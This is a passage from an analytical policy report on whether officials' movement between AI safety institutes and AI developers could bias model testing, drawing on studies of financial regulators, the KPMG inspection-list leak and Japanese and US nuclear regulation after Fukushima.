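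He corrected the view while working in government, which suggests that such assumptions can fade once a person has different colleagues and work. But his mistake was about where research should happen, and he does not say that he ever judged a model too kindly. He was also about to start an independent nonprofit when he wrote this, so he had a reason to stress the value of research outside companies. People can also report only the mistaken assumptions they have noticed, and a colleague who still held this one would think it was true.

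Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak wrote that showing it had decided a regulatory outcome would usually be impossible, because people always have several possible reasons for their beliefs. He fully conceded the problem again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016). For example, a former developer who thinks a risk is exaggerated may be biased, or may know more about it than the critics do.

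### A retained financial stake

Shares in a former employer create a more direct interest. In a hypothetical case, an official who holds £1 million of a developer's shares would lose £20,000 if a damaging finding cut the company's value by 2 per cent. This interest exists even if the company offers nothing and does not know who wrote the finding. The official may also gain from a harsh report on a rival, although a serious enough incident could lower share prices across the industry.

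An official can end this financial interest by selling the shares, as Ian Hogarth did with his stake in Anthropic after joining AISI. But the official may still have friends at the company or hope to return to it.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 news articles about AI regulation and found ten reported cases of the revolving door. In four of them, two in the United States and two in Britain, public officials still owned all or part of a company while in office. The study describes what journalists reported and does not test whether this ownership changed any decision.

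### Confidential knowledge

An official can also take knowledge to a new employer. Someone who has tested unreleased models from several companies may know where a competitor's safeguards fail, which attacks the institute plans to try next, and which dangerous abilities its tests would miss. The new employer could use this knowledge to fix real weaknesses, or to train a model that passes the tests without being any safer. Even an official who keeps every secret would find it hard to forget which lines of research had failed.

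This harm mostly comes after the official leaves, but it could influence their work beforehand. Brezis describes a market for "bureaucratic capital", the assets officials build up in office that firms will pay for, and concludes that the revolving door leads officials to build up too much of this capital. An evaluator might leave a test poorly documented because being the only person who understands it makes them more valuable. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected the people who wrote the first AI rules to be highly sought after for their connections.

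However, some of the knowledge that officials take to developers benefits everyone. A developer that hires a good evaluator may find flaws in its own models earlier. De Chiara and Schwarz also count the movement of expertise into firms as a benefit, one that would be lost if the revolving door were closed.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues asked experts how industry was influencing US AI policy. Experts pointed to agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in ten and control of information in nine. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

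The interviewees disagreed about the revolving door. Some said it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to become one once governments passed binding rules. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. But the interviews took place in January and February 2024, just as the US institute was getting its first director, and much of the discussion concerned Congress. The interviews are therefore poor evidence about testers who have since spent two years working with developers.

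One former congressional staffer said that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This could be because technical staff bring the industry's dislike of regulation with them, or because they recognise proposals that would not work. It is hard to separate capture from expertise in such cases.

Newer research covers more material but is still inconclusive. The ten revolving-door cases that Birhane and colleagues found came from two sets of articles. About a quarter of the 25 articles in the first set, drawn from a collection the researchers had compiled themselves, reported a case. In the second set, 75 Reuters articles chosen through a systematic search, only 5 per cent did. Both figures measure news coverage rather than how often officials move.

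*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined a different route for influence, using 2,664 comments that companies and others sent to US agencies. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups once the researchers allowed for comment length. The study found little support for the idea that industry captures officials through public comments alone. It did not cover private contact, such as AISI's daily conversations with developers.

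### What each mechanism predicts

The five mechanisms would produce different patterns in records of officials' decisions and later jobs. The table gives the simplest prediction for each, assuming that the cooling-off period covers industry jobs.

| Mechanism | Behaviour before leaving | Future employer against other firms | Boom in industry hiring | Cooling-off period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours for a job | More lenient as departure nears | Softer on the future employer | More leniency | Less leniency, because the reward is delayed |
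| Rigour on display | Stricter, especially in visible work | No softer, perhaps tougher | More rigour | Less rigour, because impressing employers pays less |
| Cultural capture | No change as departure nears | Softer on any firm the official identifies with | No direct effect | Little effect |
| Retained stake | No change until the official sells | Softer only if the official holds its shares | No direct effect | No effect |
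| Confidential knowledge | More effort to learn what employers value | No softer, but the employer may do better in later tests | More knowledge leaves | Knowledge goes out of date before it arrives |

A hiring boom has an uncertain effect on the career incentive. It raises industry pay, which strengthens the incentive. But if developers are hiring almost every qualified person, an official's strictness hardly changes their chance of getting a job, and *p′(s)* falls towards zero. The incentive could then shrink while more officials leave.

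Lenient treatment of a future employer is ambiguous too, because people tend to apply to companies they already admire. An official who always thought well of Anthropic might treat it leniently for years and then join it, without ever offering leniency in exchange for a job. A shift towards leniency shortly before the move would be better evidence of such an exchange than a long record of treating that company more leniently than others.

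Several mechanisms can also operate at once and offset each other. If half the departing officials became more lenient and the other half became stricter to impress employers, the average change would be close to zero, even though the prospect of a job had affected every one of them.

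## What do studies of financial regulators show?

Financial regulation is the best place to test these predictions, because researchers can match thousands of recorded decisions to the later jobs of the officials who made them. In most of the studies, officials who went on to industry were no softer in office than colleagues who stayed, and some were stricter. The results are more worrying when researchers can see how an official treated the particular firm that later hired them. Experts still disagree about what the evidence shows. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) called the research on enforcement staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) inconclusive.

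### Who leaves bank regulation, and when

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for an American bank regulator at some point. They also collected a comparison group of the same size, made up of people who had worked at the same firms but never for a regulator. Moves between regulators and the private sector, in both directions, came to about 9 per cent of the first group a year. That was less than half the rate at which the comparison group changed jobs.

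More regulators left when the economy was doing well, and more people joined around recessions. Keeping staff also became harder over time. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed for three years or more, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. The median stay was six years, but people with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate stayed about two years less than others. AI institutes have existed only during a boom in AI hiring, and their technical staff tend to be highly educated, so on this record the institutes should expect short stays.

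Lucca and colleagues also looked for signs that officials earn industry jobs by being lenient. If they do, fewer of them should leave for banks when their agency is strict. The researchers counted the most severe formal actions, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, that each federal agency took in each state and year. Departures were slightly higher when enforcement was heavy, and recruitment rose much more. In their regressions, the link between enforcement and joining a regulator was about six times as strong as the link with leaving one.

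The researchers prefer an explanation they call "regulatory schooling", in which people join a regulator to learn complicated rules and later sell that knowledge to banks. This carries its own risk that officials might favour complicated rules that make their knowledge more valuable.

The test, which Lucca and colleagues call "admittedly naïve", is weak evidence against favours. Regulators act more often when banks are in trouble, and a bank in trouble may hire a former regulator to help it recover, whatever that person did in office. Totals for an agency can't show whether the officials who left were the strict ones. The sample also leans towards younger people and those still working, who are more likely to post a CV. Lucca and colleagues cite a finding by Agarwal and co-authors that comes closer to individual conduct, which is that more state regulators moved to the private sector if they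 had given banks harsher ratings.

### Lawyers who left the SEC

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) used court records to match individuals to their own decisions. The records named 336 SEC lawyers in 284 civil cases over false company accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers later joined private law firms, and 58 per cent were still at the SEC when the data collection ended. The study used three signs of tough enforcement: how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

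Lawyers who left for law firms got much the same results as everyone else, except that they collected more in the cases that brought in any money. The clearer difference depended on where they went. Some law firms often defend clients against the SEC, and an SEC lawyer's knowledge is worth most to them. Moving from the median departing lawyer to the 75th percentile, ranked by how often their new firm did this work, went with:

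- 28 per cent higher damages;
- a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings;
- a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

This fits the expertise hypothesis, though the lawyers concerned may simply have been better at the job. The pattern held after the study controlled for education, experience and each lawyer's predicted chance of leaving. deHaan and colleagues argue that the distinction between ability and effort need not matter for policy, since enforcement was tougher either way, but it does matter when deciding whether to close the revolving door. If the hope of a job makes lawyers work harder, a ban would weaken enforcement. If law firms merely hire the most able people, a ban might keep them at the SEC for longer or deter them from joining it.

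The results differed for some subgroups. Among lawyers at the SEC's Washington headquarters, a later job at a specialist firm was associated with fewer criminal proceedings than among lawyers elsewhere. The headquarters lawyers had the best access to senior officials, and therefore the most opportunity to build influence they could sell. Damages were lower when opposing law firms employed more former SEC lawyers. Departing lawyers were also less likely to charge a chief executive in their last year at the SEC.

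Each of these results appeared in only one of the three measures. The study made at least 15 such comparisons, and at its fairly loose threshold, one or two would look significant by chance. In one comparison, lawyers bound for specialist firms were also more likely to bring criminal proceedings against local companies, which suggests greater rigour. The best check for a change of behaviour is to compare a lawyer's final year with their earlier work. Only 15 departing lawyers had cases in both periods, and their results did not differ between the two periods.

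In a smaller dataset, deHaan and colleagues also identified lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms, and found no systematic difference between their results and other lawyers'. This is modest evidence against assuming that people who come from industry, including AI institutes' recruits, will be soft on it.

The study's main weakness is that it examines only what happens after the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to do a company a favour might do better to drop the investigation before then, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated but did not charge. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contact between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this problem by looking at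 scandals with heavy press coverage, where the SEC could hardly avoid bringing charges. Any favours should then have led to lenient outcomes, but they found no sign of leniency. That is reassuring, but leniency would also be easiest to notice in these cases, which may have deterred lawyers from showing it.

The SEC lawyers went to law firms that defend accused companies, and those firms can earn more when the SEC is aggressive. None of the lawyers joined a firm they had litigated against. By contrast, an AI tester's most likely private employer is the company whose model is being tested, and a damaging finding directly harms that company.

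*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion to the SEC study. It suggests that senior regulators use active regulation and enforcement to show competence, with later private jobs in mind.

### What firms get when they hire a regulator

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, looked instead at firms after they hired former regulators. They tracked financial firms' executives from 2001 to 2015 and identified those who had worked for one of six US regulatory bodies. The number of these executives per firm rose by 24 per cent over the period. When a firm announced that it was hiring one, its share price rose on average by 0.6 per cent relative to its industry, or 0.8 per cent for appointments to the board or the top three executive positions.

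Investors may have been welcoming expertise or hoping for favours, and the price rise alone doesn't show which. Later changes at the firms point towards expertise. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average level. Borrowing also fell, and some firms cut dividends. Firms with former regulators were more likely to have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee. The effects were mostly stronger when the recruit came from an agency that supervises how much risk banks take, rather than one that polices markets. Firms that hired from an agency that did not regulate them showed no such change.

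Firms probably hire former regulators after deciding to become more cautious, perhaps because a regulator told them to, so the hire does not necessarily make the firm safer. Shive and Forster tested whether regulatory experience itself reduces risk by studying chief executives who had gained it through election to the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank. Risk at those executives' firms did not fall. An AI developer might likewise recruit an evaluator because it already intends to take testing more seriously, in which case the appointment would result from that change rather than cause it.

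The study also checked whether firms got lighter treatment in the two years before and after a hire, and found little evidence of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines. It concludes only that any favours were not flagrant. It could count only public actions, so it would have missed cases where a supervisor decided not to write a warning.

### How people treat the firm that hires them

Credit-rating analysts work for private companies rather than the government, but their work is closer to AI testing than a prosecutor's is. They publish judgements about other people's products, and others act on those judgements, but the analysts can't forbid anything. Two studies of these analysts are often contrasted.

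Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. They compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. If an analyst's rating of a future employer rose relative to the others, an improvement in the company's finances is unlikely to be the reason, because the other agencies would have seen it too. Before switching jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of other companies.

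Market measures of the companies' credit quality show that the inflated ratings became less informative, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that the analysts knew something good about these companies that others had missed. According to deHaan and colleagues, an earlier version of the study found that the same analysts had tended to be tough raters until their last year. An exchange of favours would produce a similar pattern, which is hard to explain by a lasting admiration for the future employer. But the study concerns people who joined companies they had rated, so it does not show how the prospect of a job affects everyone else.

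*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) is more encouraging, finding that more accurate analysts at the rating agency Moody's were more likely to move to prestigious investment banks. Kempf linked 245 analysts to 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (bundles of loans sold to investors) issued between 2000 and 2009. She measured each analyst's accuracy using corrections that a separate team at Moody's later made to the ratings. About 27 per cent of the analysts went on to a prestigious investment bank that sold this kind of debt. Analysts one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78 per cent, or 5.5 percentage points, more likely to get such a job.

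Kempf then tested whether the prospect of a job made analysts more accurate. She used two things that changed an analyst's chance of being hired regardless of talent: sudden changes in the number of jobs at investment banks, and the departure of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated different products. With both methods, accuracy improved by 38 to 44 per cent when the likelihood of a bank job rose by one standard deviation. The second method is open to some doubt, because people who join an agency in the same year may resemble one another in ways that affect their work.

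Her measure is also limited because it compares analysts at one agency who were rating similar products at the same time. If everyone at Moody's was too optimistic about mortgages before the financial crisis, the most accurate analyst could still have been badly wrong. Studies that compare colleagues cannot detect a bias that all of them share, which is the sort cultural capture would produce.

The two studies conflict less than it seems from their headlines. In a 2016 draft, Kempf reported that departing analysts were not more accurate on securities that their future employers had sold. According to the later summary, optimism did not improve an analyst's overall chance of being hired, but optimism about a bank's deal raised the chance of being hired by that bank.

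An analyst can be rigorous in general but lenient towards one firm, and an average will hide the leniency. Suppose an analyst rates 100 deals, ten of them from a future employer. If the analyst is 20 per cent less accurate than colleagues on those ten deals but 10 per cent more accurate on the other 90, the analyst is still 7 per cent more accurate on average.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) applies a similar test outside finance, to US patent examiners, some of whom leave for firms that file patent applications. Each examiner decides applications from many firms, so the study could compare how the same examiner treated a future employer and other firms. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms that looked like prospective employers, and the effect was strongest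 in years when firms were hiring. The resulting patents were of lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them.

The most worrying of these results for an AI institute is the generosity towards prospective employers, which suggests that the hope of a job can affect decisions about firms the official never joins. If so, a register of people who had moved to developers would miss part of the problem. However, citations are a crude measure of whether a patent deserved approval, and routine patent decisions differ a good deal from contested judgements about AI incidents.

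| Study | Decisions measured | General pattern | Treatment of the eventual employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucca and colleagues | Severe actions by bank regulators | Slightly more departures when enforcement was heavy | Not measured |
| deHaan and colleagues | Outcomes of SEC cases | As strict as colleagues, or stricter | No case of joining a law firm on the other side |
| Shive and Forster | Public enforcement and fines | Not measured for individual officials | Little sign of leniency |
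| Cornaggia and colleagues | Credit ratings of companies | No inflation for other companies | Inflated before the move |
| Kempf | Credit ratings of securitised debt | More accurate than colleagues | No more accurate than colleagues |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent applications | More generous to likely employers too | More generous |

Studies that track individual decisions about a future employer mostly find leniency. Shive and Forster find little leniency, but they look at a whole agency's public actions, and the person who left may have had no say in those. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post introducing an academic article, similarly argues that the revolving door covers more than one practice and that the debate has been too binary. For AI institutes, the useful distinction is between a tester's work in general and their work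 on a company they might join.

### The stolen inspection lists

None of these studies measures what happens when someone takes an oversight body's secrets to a firm. The best-known case of this involves the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American audit firms. It examines some of each firm's audits and keeps its selection secret beforehand. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had been doing badly in these inspections.

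In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspections official, who brought confidential documents with him, including a list of KPMG audits due for inspection. Cynthia Holder, who was still at the PCAOB, gave him more information and then joined KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB employee, leaked the selections for 2016 and 2017 while hoping for a job at the firm. KPMG staff used the 2016 list to review the chosen audits again before the inspectors saw them.

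The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner reported having received advance word of an inspection. That April the firm dismissed five partners and another employee. Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams.

Wada offered confidential knowledge as a favour in the hope of a job, which combines two of the mechanisms that could bias an official. The case is weak evidence of how common such conduct is, but it shows why a firm might steal the details of a secret test. Inspectors look at a few audits to learn about all of them, which works only if the firm can't tell which ones they will choose. Once KPMG had improved the chosen audits, those files no longer represented the rest.

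An AI institute's private tests depend on secrecy in the same way. A few hundred questions about weapons or hacking represent everything a model might be asked, and a developer that knew them could train the model to refuse those questions while still answering similar ones. AI tests may be easier to exploit than audit inspections because an institute may want to reuse a test to compare models over time, while the PCAOB picks new audits every year. Someone who only remembered a test would also leave no evidence for investigators, unlike Sweet, who took documents.

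### Examiners who work inside banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, bases some of its examiners at the banks they supervise. These examiners remain on the Federal Reserve's payroll, so they could become sympathetic to a bank even if they have never worked for it and never will.

In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, wrote a confidential report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. He described a culture in which staff deferred to banks, looked for consensus and were afraid to speak up. Staff he interviewed said that colleagues who dealt with one bank every day could come to see matters as the bank did. The interviews took place after the crisis, so hindsight may have sharpened some of the criticism, but the report is still valuable because it draws on the accounts of people who worked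 there.

Two years later the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts. In some extracts, examiners sounded hesitant to challenge the bank.

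The New York Fed denied that it had fired Segarra over her findings, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right about Goldman. The recordings are strong evidence of how some examiners talked, but they can't show what other examiners would have decided on the same facts. Segarra, who took the hardest line in this dispute, had worked for large banks before she became an examiner.

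In 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, reviewed the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks. It found that the Federal Reserve had policies to protect examiners' independence but needed to implement them better. The review did not measure whether examiners' judgements were biased.

These cases matter for AI institutes because staff can work closely with a developer every day without ever having been employed by one. A tester may spend months solving problems with a developer's engineers and need their help again for the next model. An institute that stopped hiring from developers would still have this problem, and would lose people who, like Segarra, know from experience what a company should have in place.

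### What carries over to AI institutes

The first big difference is the number of possible employers. In 2003 alone, 398 law firms defended clients in civil cases brought by the SEC, according to deHaan and colleagues, so an SEC lawyer who annoyed one firm could apply to many others. CAISI works with about five large developers, so a tester there who wants to stay in frontier AI can expect almost any finding to concern a possible future employer. The studies of analysts and patent examiners give most cause for worry in this situation.

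A small market could also give testers a stronger incentive to be rigorous, since word of good work would spread quickly among five companies. Kempf's results suggest that this effect could be large, but also that the same tester might be careful with four companies and generous to the fifth.

None of these studies separates the effect of a shareholding from the effect of a future job. The evidence that recruits from law firms were no softer at the SEC is therefore little reason to expect the same of a recruit who has kept shares in an AI developer.

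The greatest obstacle is the lack of recorded decisions. Kempf had about 100 ratings for each analyst, and Moody's later corrected the ones that proved wrong. An AI institute publishes far fewer findings, usually as the work of a team, and often no one outside can repeat the test. Suppose researchers wanted to compare findings by testers who later joined a developer with findings by testers who did not. With *n* findings in each group, and a share *p* of all findings rated severe, the smallest difference they could reliably detect is roughly:

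*2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)*

The figure 2.8 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If half of all findings are severe and each group has 20 findings, the smallest detectable difference is about 44 percentage points. The study would therefore probably not detect a difference if future employees of developers rated 30 per cent of problems severe and their colleagues rated 60 per cent severe. With 500 findings in each group, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 9 points.

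A study that found no bias at AISI or CAISI would be very weak evidence for some years. The institutes could make later studies possible by recording who made each severity judgement, what the first draft said and who changed it. The EU AI Office may produce usable data sooner, because its new enforcement powers should lead to formal decisions about named companies. But unless the office also recorded the cases it chose not to pursue, researchers would face the same gap in the data that limits the SEC study.

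## What does the record of nuclear regulation show?

The evidence on nuclear regulation comes mostly from official inquiries and single cases. It includes nothing like the thousands of ratings and court cases that finance researchers can match to officials' later jobs. But investigators with legal powers can read internal documents and question the people involved, so an inquiry can show how a regulator came to leave a known danger alone, which the studies of SEC lawyers could not do.

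Governments hold inquiries after disasters. They rarely investigate a regulator that has equally close ties to industry but has had no accident, so nobody can say how often such ties do harm. Witnesses also know how events turned out, and may remember a danger as obvious when it looked debatable at the time. Inquiries are therefore good evidence of what officials knew and did, but much weaker evidence of what they would have done without the ties.

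Japan is the main case. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission (国会事故調), which interviewed 1,167 people, counting repeats, for more than 900 hours and made over 2,000 requests for documents. Its report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書* (2012), called the accident man-made and traced it to the breakdown of safety oversight.

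### What the regulators left undone

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) supervised nuclear plants and was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body under the Cabinet Office, wrote the safety guidelines.

In 1993 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission decided that plants did not have to prepare for a long loss of all alternating-current power. It considered the event unlikely and the plants robust enough. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission later found that the Nuclear Safety Commission had asked the operators to write the reasons for this decision. The inquiry's English summary attributes the request to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), but it also states that the Japanese text prevails where the two differ.

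The Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its earthquake guidelines in 2006, and NISA asked operators to check their plants against them. TEPCO said it would finish its final report by June 2009, then internally postponed it to January 2016. TEPCO and NISA knew that the Fukushima Daiichi plant needed strengthening, yet TEPCO did not reinforce reactors 1 to 3, which later melted down. NISA treated the checks as voluntary and allowed the delay.

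By 2006 NISA and TEPCO also knew that a tsunami higher than the site would cut all power. NISA knew that TEPCO was putting off a response but gave the company no clear instruction.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made American plants prepare equipment and training for a total loss of power. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to Japanese operators. The inquiry thought the accident might have been prevented if NISA had shared them, with the sensitive parts removed, and required operators to act. Excessive secrecy would explain this failure at least as well as capture.

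The inquiry used the term "regulatory capture" and described a reversal of roles in which the companies led the regulators. TEPCO feared that new rules would keep its reactors idle and weaken its position in court, so it lobbied against them through the electricity industry's federation. According to the inquiry, the regulators gave way because they knew less than the operators, feared lawsuits over plants they had already declared safe, and, in NISA's case, were part of METI. The inquiry's conclusions do not list the hope of a job at a utility among the reasons.

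The regulators' weakness is only part of the explanation, because it allowed TEPCO to neglect the tsunami risk but did not force every company to do so. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant had the same regulators and was closer to the earthquake's epicentre, but it stood on higher ground and shut down safely.

### Jobs for officials, and a ministry with two aims

In Japan, officials' moves into industry are called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". After the accident, METI found that 68 of its former elite officials had taken top positions at the country's 12 electricity suppliers over 50 years, five of them at TEPCO, according to The Japan Times' *Utilities got 68 ex-bureaucrats via amakudari* (2011). Thirteen held senior posts at the time of the count. Toru Ishida, who had run METI's energy agency until 2010, became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011 and resigned that spring amid public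 criticism.

The practice owed a lot to how ministries managed careers. The Diplomat's *The Problem with Amakudari* (2011) describes officials competing for fewer and fewer senior posts, with the losers expected to retire to protect the winners' seniority. A ministry that works like this needs jobs for its retired officials, so the whole organisation has a reason to stay on good terms with utilities, whereas the favour hypothesis concerns one official's hopes. Even an official who never wanted a utility job might have avoided spoiling colleagues' prospects.

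People also moved from industry into government, a practice the Japanese call *amaagari*, or "ascent to heaven". Government bodies that lacked nuclear specialists took in engineers from utilities and reactor makers, often temporarily. This reduced the shortage of knowledge, but the regulators still depended on the companies for their expertise.

METI's count covers the whole ministry, so some of the 68 may never have dealt with reactor safety, and it includes no evidence tying any of them to a safety decision. NISA's parent ministry also wanted more nuclear power, which gave NISA a reason to be lenient regardless of where its officials hoped to work next.

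The inquiry's findings can be used to separate these causes roughly. The Nuclear Safety Commission was outside METI but still had operators write its reasons, which is better explained by dependence on their knowledge than by pressure from a parent ministry. NISA's tolerance of TEPCO's delays is harder to explain by such dependence, because NISA understood the danger well enough. METI's policy, fear of lawsuits and the hope of later jobs would all have encouraged that leniency, but the findings cannot show how much each contributed.

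### The no-return rule

Officials in Japanese ministries usually change posts every few years. Someone at NISA could supervise reactors for two years and then move to a METI office that promoted nuclear power, under superiors who remembered any trouble they had caused. The inquiry recommended a "no-return rule" for the staff of a new regulator, from the start and without exceptions. Such a rule gives officials less reason to please a ministry, because they cannot go back to it.

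The government's first version of the rule would have covered only seven senior officials out of 485 staff, according to unnamed sources cited in Sekine's Asahi Shimbun article *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency*. The act that the Diet passed in June 2012 extended the rule to everyone in the new regulator's secretariat. For the first five years, it allowed exceptions where an official's motivation or aptitude made a transfer unavoidable.

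The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened that September. The English text of its founding act, which the authority publishes, places it under the Environment Ministry and requires its chairman and commissioners to act independently.

The rule bars transfers to government organisations that promote nuclear power. It does not stop METI officials from joining the authority, and most of the original staff came from NISA. By July 2022 former METI officials held the top three posts in the secretariat. These appointments did not breach the rule, and the rule may even have contributed to them by keeping former METI officials at the authority until they were senior enough to run it. These officials no longer depended on METI for promotion, but they could still share its assumptions.

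A METI background does not determine how someone will regulate. *Toshiyuki Koganeya*, a short NRC biography, describes an official who joined METI in 1994 and worked on energy policy before moving to nuclear regulation in 2011. He later helped lead the reform of Japan's plant inspections, drawing on expertise he gained during a year at the NRC, a foreign regulator, rather than from a Japanese utility.

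Some managers still expect to return to another ministry. 原子力規制庁's *管理職への任用状況等について（令和７年度）* (2026) gives official figures for October 2025, which appear to show eight managers on loan from other ministries, in a secretariat with 58 managers. The figures do not name the ministries. A loan from one with no role in promoting nuclear power would be consistent with the rule.

The rule's effect on recruitment is hard to isolate because it took effect just after an accident that made the whole field less attractive. It plausibly puts off officials who want a varied career, and it may keep those who join for longer. The authority's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, told a symposium in January 2026 that fewer students now wanted to study nuclear subjects or work in the industry. His slides, *原子力規制における人材育成* (山中 2026), also list problems with the career paths of the authority's own staff. They include figures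 for five technical fields in which successful candidates would fill only 43 to 66 per cent of planned posts. The headcounts are far too large to cover the authority alone, so they suggest a general shortage of engineers.

The authority nevertheless had 1,064 staff in 2025, more than twice the 485 first planned. Much of the growth came in 2014, when it absorbed a public body that had given NISA technical support. It could add that many specialists without hiring from utilities because they already worked elsewhere in Japan's public sector.

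### What happened after the reform

The authority's independence was tested early, in January 2013, when Tetsuo Nayuki, a senior official, gave Japan Atomic Power a draft assessment of the geological faults under its Tsuruga plant about a week before publication. The Japan Times' *Senior NRA official axed over data leak* (2013) reported that the authority removed him and that its chairman called the leak thoughtless. The authority acted quickly and in public, but the no-return rule could not have prevented the leak because it does not cover contact with companies.

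After Fukushima, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with extensions meant to be rare, but in 2022 the government wanted to let them run longer. According to Hajime Matsukubo of the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a group that opposes nuclear power, the secretariat of the Nuclear Regulation Authority began meetings and calls with METI on 28 July, two months before the authority's commissioners asked for contact with METI on 28 September (松久保 2023, *原子力規制庁・資源エネルギー庁の運転期間延長事前検討問題*). The secretariat admitted the earlier talks only in December, after the group had published internal documents.

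The authority's staff had discussed the length of reactor operation with METI, the ministry promoting nuclear power, for two months before the commissioners took up the question, much as the old arrangement had allowed. Former METI officials ran the secretariat by then, so a link between the talks and their careers is plausible. But the authority had said in 2020 that the length of operation was a matter of energy policy, and any regulator would need to talk to the ministry that was changing the law. The secrecy of the talks is therefore more worrying than the fact that they took place.

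The government later removed the 40-year limit from the reactor safety law. In *劣化する原子力規制*, 満田 (2026), Kanna Mitsuta of the environmental group FoE Japan treats this as part of a wider decline in nuclear regulation. She also argues that the authority meets repeatedly with operators and their trade association but never with critical experts or citizens' groups. Her complaint is about access, which a rule on officials' next posts does not affect.

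Kazuto Suzuki, a University of Tokyo professor who took part in a private review ten years after the accident, made a different criticism of the authority. In his slides, *第二民間事故調の報告*, he accepts that the form of regulation had changed but argues that old habits survived in practice, including attention to trivial specifications at the expense of larger risks. He also found that operators and the regulator lacked a common language for discussing how much uncertainty to accept. Greater distance from the industry would not solve that problem and might make it worse.

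The authority has also continued to borrow people from industry. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by Matsukubo's group, found staff from regulated companies and their subcontractors in the authority's licensing departments and regional offices. These staff are not allowed to handle their own company's business. The group accepted that their share of the workforce was not particularly high, but said the number had risen significantly since 2012.

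### American inspectors and commissioners

The Washington Times (2011) contrasted Japan with the United States, which separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in the 1970s, when it closed the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety. This removed the kind of conflict that existed inside the parent ministry of NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, but the NRC still had to keep its own people independent.

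The NRC bases resident inspectors full-time at nuclear plants, normally at least two to a site. Like the Federal Reserve's examiners inside banks, they work for the regulator but spend their days among the company's staff. They walk through the plant, watch tests and read maintenance records, so they can notice problems that a visitor would miss. The NRC limits them to seven years at one site because inspectors who stay too long might trust the staff too readily or come to see the plant's weaknesses as normal.

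When inspectors rotate, their sites lose local knowledge. A departing inspector may remember which pump keeps failing or which manager plays down bad news, and the successor has to learn this from scratch. If learning a plant takes a year, that is about 14 per cent of a seven-year posting, but it would be half of a two-year one. Moving also disrupts inspectors' families, which can make the posts harder to fill. The NRC can reduce the loss of knowledge by replacing a site's inspectors at different times.

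Neither rotating staff nor having a separate regulator guarantees strict oversight, and a regulator can be lenient without exchanging staff with industry. In 2001, the NRC's staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection of possible cracks, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the owner financial harm had strongly influenced the delay.

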